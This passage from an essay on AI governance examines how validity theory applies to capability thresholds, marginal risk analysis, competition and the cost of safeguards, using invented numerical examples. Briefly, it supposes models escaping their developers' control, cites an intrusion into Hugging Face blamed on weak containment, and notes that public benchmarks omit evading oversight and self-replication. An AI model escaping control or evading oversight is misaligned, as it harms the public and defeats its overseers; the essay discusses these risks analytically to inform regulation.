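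But competition could influence a classification even without a clause about rivals, because a company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold also knows how much a delay would cost.

### Does restraint by one company help?

Anthropic calls the reasoning behind such decisions *marginal risk analysis*. If other developers already offer a dangerous capability, one developer's restraint prevents little harm. Suppose four companies offer models that could help someone build a weapon. The yearly chance of an attack is 10 per cent if any company lacks safeguards and 1 per cent if all four have them. If none has safeguards and one company adds them, the chance stays at 10 per cent, because the attacker uses one of the other three models.

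All four companies can make the same argument. Each would be right that its own safeguards made no difference, but together they would be responsible for 9 percentage points of risk. Anthropic defines its analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, but those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone. The companies could avoid them by acting together, or a government could make them do so. A company's argument is stronger when a rival has published a model for anyone to download, since nobody can take it back.

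It is also much weaker for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Suppose instead that each of four unprotected models has an independent 3 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.97^4 \approx 11.5\%.$$

If one company protects its model completely, the chance falls to $1 - 0.97^3$, or about 8.7 per cent, whatever the others do. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face even if every rival had been careless. A company that justifies a decision by marginal risk should therefore say which kind of danger it means.

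The second part of Anthropic's case for continuing is that a careful company can make others more careful by staying near the front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence is that rivals become interested in a practice, which doesn't mean that they adopt it. It would be more useful to know how often a rival adopted a costly safeguard because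 Anthropic had it, and how much sooner rivals released models because Anthropic was ahead.

Promises that depend on other companies could solve the problem if enough companies made them. Suppose all four developers promise to use strong safeguards as long as they can confirm that the other three do. The promise would give them no excuse to drop safeguards they all used, but it wouldn't require them to start using any. The companies would need a way to get all four to adopt strong safeguards, and then to check one another. Amodei's proposals for legislation include compulsory testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside each company, and limits on the speed of development. The evaluators could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's second promise requires, but only if every company had them and let them share their findings.

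## Should these effects count as evidence about where an AI threshold sits?

A developer might want a higher threshold because safeguards are expensive, because a rival has released a similar model, or because its test exaggerates the danger. Only the last reason should change anyone's mind about how dangerous a model is.

### One line and several reasons to move it

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that safeguards cost $C$ whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous, and that they avert harm $H$ if it is. When the probability of danger is $p$, safeguards avert an expected harm of $pH$, so they are worth applying if

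$$pH \ge C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \frac{C}{H}.$$

This is the expected-loss rule for passing scores, adapted to a precaution whose burden is the same whether or not the danger is real. With $C = 2$ and $H = 40$, the highest tolerable probability of danger is 2/40, or 5 per cent. If scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test of dangerous capabilities correspond to probabilities of 2, 4, 8 and 12 per cent, the threshold falls between 50 and 60.

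If the cost of safeguards doubles, the tolerable level rises to 10 per cent and the line moves to between 60 and 70. A rival's release could have the same effect by halving the harm that safeguards avert, since some attackers would use the rival's model instead. Either way, a model that scores 60 no longer needs safeguards, but its score still means an 8 per cent chance of danger.

Suppose instead that evaluators find the test understates danger by half. Every probability doubles, so the four scores correspond to 4, 8, 16 and 24 per cent. At the original tolerable level of 5 per cent, the threshold falls to a score between 40 and 50. Unlike the higher cost or the rival's release, this finding changes what a score means.

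The burden of a threshold is therefore evidence about $C$, and competition is mostly evidence about $H$. Missed dangers are more ambiguous, because they may lead investigators to revise either what a score means or how much harm a dangerous model does. A score of 50 means a 4 per cent chance of danger, so about 2 in every 50 models with that score will be dangerous, and finding one is no surprise. If 6 of 50 were dangerous, which would happen by chance only about one time in 70, evaluators should suspect that the chance is higher than 4 per cent. Investigators might instead learn that a dangerous model does twice as much harm as they had thought. The tolerable level would then fall to $2/80$, or 2.5 per cent, and the line would again move to between 40 and 50, although every score would mean what it did before.

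### What would each position allow?

Messick, Popham, Borsboom and Kane were writing about tests of people, so the entries below are inferences about how their arguments would apply to an AI threshold.

| Position | Burden | Missed dangers | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messick's condition | Counts against validity if a flaw in the test causes false alarms | Count if the test leaves out a dangerous ability | Counts if rivalry leads developers to lower scores without lowering danger |
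| Popham and Cizek | A reason for or against the use | Usually the same, but occasionally show that people have misread the scores | A reason for or against the use |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Outside validity | Might suggest that danger has no influence on scores | Outside validity |
| Kane | Bears on the policy assumption | Bear on either assumption | Bears on the policy assumption |
| The 2014 *Standards* | Counts if lawmakers promised a light burden | Count, because protection is the promised benefit | Counts if lawmakers promised to protect competition |

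All these positions allow burden and competition to influence where the threshold is set. Popham could move it to between 60 and 70 when the cost doubled, as long as nobody called the move a finding about validity. Borsboom and colleagues' definition leaves the choice of threshold open. None of these positions would let a regulator conclude from the cost of an accurate test that a model is less dangerous.

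The *Standards* have an odd implication for laws like California's. If legislators were held to the same rules as test developers, those in California who promised to spare startups would have to provide evidence that the revenue threshold does so, but a legislature that made no such promise would not, even if its law drove more startups out of business.

Kane's scheme fits the example best because each finding belongs under one of its assumptions, the probabilities under the descriptive assumption and $C/H$ under the policy assumption.

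### Consequential validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers who use the term "consequential validity" mostly mean something broader than Messick's condition. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, helped bring the idea into computer science as one of seven aspects of construct validity. They hold that nobody should use measurements where the consequences would compromise values that people wish to uphold.

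Their examples include two different kinds of harm. American health systems used predicted costs of care to choose patients for extra help, on the assumption that patients who cost more need more. But patients with less access to care cost less for the same needs, and in one such model only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black. This harm came from a poor measure of need, so it meets Messick's condition. In the other example, a kitchen designer uses a person's standing height to place a countertop, which a wheelchair user can't reach. This harm could occur even if standing height were measured perfectly. If it counts against validity, then presumably the burden an accurate threshold places on a startup does too.

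*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a reason to include consequences, which is that how something is measured changes how people understand it. For example, once a law presumes that AI models above $10^{25}$ operations pose systemic risk, officials may start to treat that number as the definition of "systemic risk." That would change what the term means, which most compliance costs don't do.

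Much of this work is about fairness between groups of people. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) summarises Messick's consequential aspect as the risks a score poses for bias, fairness and distributive justice. The costs to developers and the effects on competition hardly come up.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the idea further. In a hypothetical example of measuring how often an AI system produces text that demeans social groups, they count effects on the people who label the text, such as burnout and unfair pay. These are good reasons to treat labellers better, but unfair pay doesn't show that the labels are wrong. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that consequential validity has a "very different focus" from the other kinds of evidence they discuss, which seems a good reason to report it separately.

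In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) treat consequential validity as one of five forms of validity, rather than merging them all into construct validity as Messick did. They address thresholds directly, but only in a footnote, where they point out that a claim can be invalid even when the measurement is perfect, if the threshold ignores the actual consequences of misclassification. In the example, the 8 per cent figure could be exactly right and the claim "this model needs no safeguards" could still be wrong, because the tolerable level was set too high. This point is very close to Kane's policy assumption.

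Salaudeen and colleagues also worry about Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as one way to identify systemic risk. If the benchmarks don't capture risk, the classification may be meaningless and create a false sense of security. This worry is about what the scores mean, and researchers can investigate it without waiting for the law to harm anyone.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers content, criterion and construct validity, but not consequences. It cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, in which 61.6 per cent of the coverage relevant to EU regulation concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers may test for these privately, but a regulator who relied on public benchmarks would miss them wherever it set the threshold. *What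 AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree when they are supposed to measure the same thing and diverge when they are supposed to measure different things. A study like this could change the meaning of a score of 60 before anyone had paid for safeguards.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Borsboom's and Kane's accounts as complementary, since one is about what validity is and the other is about how to establish it. They write the inference from a benchmark as

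$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

meaning that the measurements $M$ support a conclusion $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. They apply this to scientific conclusions, but it extends easily to a threshold. To get from "the model scored 60" to "the company should apply safeguards", we have to assume both that 60 means 8 per cent and that 8 per cent is too much. Evidence about cost bears only on the second assumption.

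Few frameworks test the step from a rating to a decision. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scale for rating how mature AI agents are, explicitly includes a step from an agent's level to a decision about using the agent. It offers evidence for parts of two earlier steps, which concern whether the ratings are accurate and whether other raters would agree, but none yet for the step to a decision.

### From tolerable risk to a capability line

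Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the fullest discussion in AI governance of how much risk is tolerable, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They use *risk threshold* for a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, and *capability threshold* for the abilities at which a model needs extra safeguards. They recommend choosing the risk threshold first, then mapping how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally finding the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

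Suppose a government will tolerate an extra 1 per cent chance a year of a mass-casualty attack and expects ten groups to attempt one. A model that scores 50 would add 0.05 percentage points to each group's chance of success, and a model that scores 60 would add 0.2 points. The extra risk is then about 0.5 per cent at a score of 50 and 2 per cent at 60, so the capability threshold belongs between those two scores.

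If better policing cuts the number of attempts to four, the extra risk at a score of 60 falls to about 0.8 per cent and the threshold can rise above 60. A score of 60 still indicates the same capability, but it now indicates a lower risk from release. Anyone who reports a score should therefore say whether it stands for a capability or a risk.

Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict. They want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it, because there is little data on past incidents and estimates of AI risk are unreliable.

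They describe two ways to take the cost of safeguards into account. A regulator can tolerate more risk when safeguards cost more, as in the $C/H$ example. Or it can set two limits, as the UK does for nuclear plants. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable whatever the cost, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, an operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

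In the example, using two limits would lead to different decisions from the simple $C/H$ rule. Suppose the limits are 3 and 10 per cent. A model that scores 70, with a 12 per cent chance of danger, needs safeguards even if their cost rises from 2 to 8. At a score of 60, safeguards avert an expected harm of $0.08 \times 40 = 3.2$. If their cost doubles to 4, it exceeds the benefit but not grossly, so the company still has to apply them, whereas under the simple rule it could stop applying them.

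The right limits are far from settled. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across the industries and countries in one survey. A regulator copying another industry's limit could therefore justify almost any level by choosing the right industry.

More recent publications describe a similar gap. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, although newer work proposes numerical risk tiers and models of specific scenarios. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which estimates cyberattack risk using networks of linked probabilities, calls the lack of agreed criteria for intolerable risk a persistent challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*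 (2025) scores OpenAI's framework at only 20 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. The framework describes severe harm but doesn't set a maximum probability for it or explicitly connect its capability thresholds to that description.

Competition makes the tolerable level depend on who sets it. Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, so that a company acting alone can avert a harm of only 10 instead of 40. If its safeguards cost 2, its tolerable level is $2/10$, or 20 per cent. A regulator that covers both companies can avert the full harm of 40 at a cost of 4, so its tolerable level is $4/40$, or 10 per cent. A model with a 12 per cent chance of danger would need safeguards under the regulator's rule but not under the company's. A rival's release is therefore much better evidence about a company's threshold than about a government's. Koessler and colleagues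 warn that if companies include competitors' models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Cost disguised as danger

One objection to counting costs is that people will pass them off as findings about danger. A company that doesn't want to apply safeguards to a model that scores 60 could argue that the safeguards cost 4 instead of 2, which an auditor could check against its accounts. Or it could argue that a score of 60 really means 4 per cent, which looks scientific and is harder for an outsider to dispute. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to encourage low estimates for this reason, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

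But banning any mention of cost would make companies more tempted to disguise objections about cost as claims about danger. A company that can't object to the expense has to argue that there is no danger, or give up. Letting it argue openly about cost removes part of the motive for the disguise, but not all of it, because a company would usually rather seem safe than seem concerned about money.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing an estimate among them. For a biological attack, different people could estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. No single assessor would then control the result. But small biases would multiply. If each of five assessors shaded a probability downwards by 20 per cent, the combined estimate would be

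$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

of the true figure. Dividing up the work doesn't help much if all the assessors depend on the company.

### Evidence from the people who pay

Developers know most about what safeguards cost and have a reason to exaggerate that cost. If a company reports a cost of 6 when the true cost is 2, the tolerable level rises from 5 to 15 per cent, and even a model that scores 70 avoids the safeguards.

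Excluding evidence about cost wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, because regulators also have to rely on developers for much of the evidence about danger. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

The regulator can make it harder for developers to exaggerate costs. For example, it could ask for a cost estimate before anyone tests the model, when the developer doesn't yet know how large an estimate it would need. Jaeger's method protects judges' first ratings in the same way. The regulator could later compare the estimate with what the developer spent. Having two limits also helps, because a developer can't use cost to excuse a model above the upper one.

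Developers may also leave out burdens that fall on others, such as researchers whose questions a filter blocks. A regulator that wants to know the full burden also has to ask users, who are less organised than an industry association.

### People with no seat on the panel

The bar exam's standard is meant to protect clients, but judges, attorneys and educators wrote it. Developers pay for AI safeguards, while strangers may suffer if there are none. The $C/H$ rule treats a million dollars saved by a company as offsetting a million dollars of expected harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

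Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds rely heavily on adding up harms and benefits, but show how regulators in other industries have limited this. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where they endanger vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Many regulators set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues also think governments have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds, and suggest consulting the public. Costs can therefore count as evidence about where a threshold sits, but they aren't enough to justify exposing someone to a risk, however large.

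People outside the industry can contribute more easily if the question about values is separated from the technical one. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer said it was fair because a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Critics said it was unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a score like this can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between them is a choice between values, and that the mathematics hid this choice from the people it affected.

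The same applies to an AI threshold. Someone who lives near a chemical plant probably can't judge whether a score of 60 means an 8 per cent chance of danger, but can have an opinion on whether 8 per cent is too much. But an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world, so no national regulator can consult everyone at risk.

### Costs weighed in private

Setting the threshold on danger alone doesn't avoid these problems, because knowing that a model has an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous doesn't tell a company whether to apply safeguards. A line between scores of 50 and 60 implies that the tolerable chance of danger is between 4 and 8 per cent. If safeguards cost 2, it also implies that the harm they avert is between 25 and 50. Whoever drew the line has in effect made these judgements, even if nobody wrote them down. Koessler and colleagues say that companies already make such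 choices implicitly when they decide what to develop and release.

Popham and Cizek never wanted anyone to ignore a standard's downsides, so the objection applies to officials who ask only for evidence about danger, not to researchers who just want to reserve the word "validity" for the meaning of scores.

A public decision also does not guarantee that anyone has weighed the costs. California's legislators set their revenue threshold publicly, but without an estimate of the burden.

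### Keeping the reasons apart

A company or regulator could answer much of this criticism by keeping a public record with separate entries for the claim about danger, the level of danger considered tolerable, and the reasons for each change to the threshold.

The entry on danger would cover what counts as danger, what scores near the line mean, and how evaluators tested the models. *Position* (2025), a different paper from Wallach and colleagues' of the same name, proposes an "Evaluation Card" that begins with what a higher score should mean. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends recording the evidence for every step between a benchmark result and a claim about its use. In his example from legal research, a benchmark and a study of a system in use are each sound, but the evidence from one doesn't carry over to the other. Likewise, good tests of single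 agents and a good study of how one company supervises its staff's agents might provide no evidence of what a thousand agents would do together.

The entry on the tolerable level would give a maximum probability for each severity of harm, along with the estimates of $C$ and $H$ used to set it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks companies to state this maximum separately from the indicators they use to monitor risk. They should state it before seeing a model's results, since Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

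The last entry matters because changes can cancel out. Suppose that the cost of safeguards doubles, and that evaluators later discover that the test understates danger by half:

| Event | Meaning of a score of 60 | Tolerable level | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 8% | 5% | Between 50 and 60 |
| Cost of safeguards doubles | 8% | 10% | Between 60 and 70 |
| Test proves to understate danger by half | 16% | 10% | Between 50 and 60 |

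The threshold ends up where it started, so someone who saw only the threshold couldn't tell that anything had changed. A model that scores 50 is now twice as likely to be dangerous as people first thought, and it goes without safeguards only because safeguards have become more expensive.

A company should also record its reasons for leaving a threshold unchanged. Koessler and colleagues describe a company that finds its capability threshold allows more risk than it meant to tolerate, but decides not to change it. The company might tolerate more risk because it thinks the model's abilities bring large benefits. Or it might distrust the new risk estimate and so doubt the danger claim. If it records only that it reviewed and kept the threshold, nobody reading the record can tell whether more research could change its mind.

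Separate entries won't free the danger claim from value judgements, because somebody has to decide what counts as danger. Suppose a model with a score of 60 has an 8 per cent chance of causing a harm of 40 and a further 12 per cent chance of causing a harm of 10. If the company starts to count the smaller harm as danger, the probability of danger rises from 8 to 20 per cent and the average harm when it occurs falls from 40 to 22, although evaluators have learned nothing about the model. The record should therefore show this as a change of definition.

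The entries can also differ when other people repeat the result. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that a sound argument for one interpretation of a score doesn't show whether people elsewhere have turned that interpretation into a larger claim. A company might say that a model with a score of 60 is "above the threshold", and a newspaper might report that the model is dangerous. On the original figures, 92 per cent of models with that score are harmless, so the company should publish the probability next to the label.
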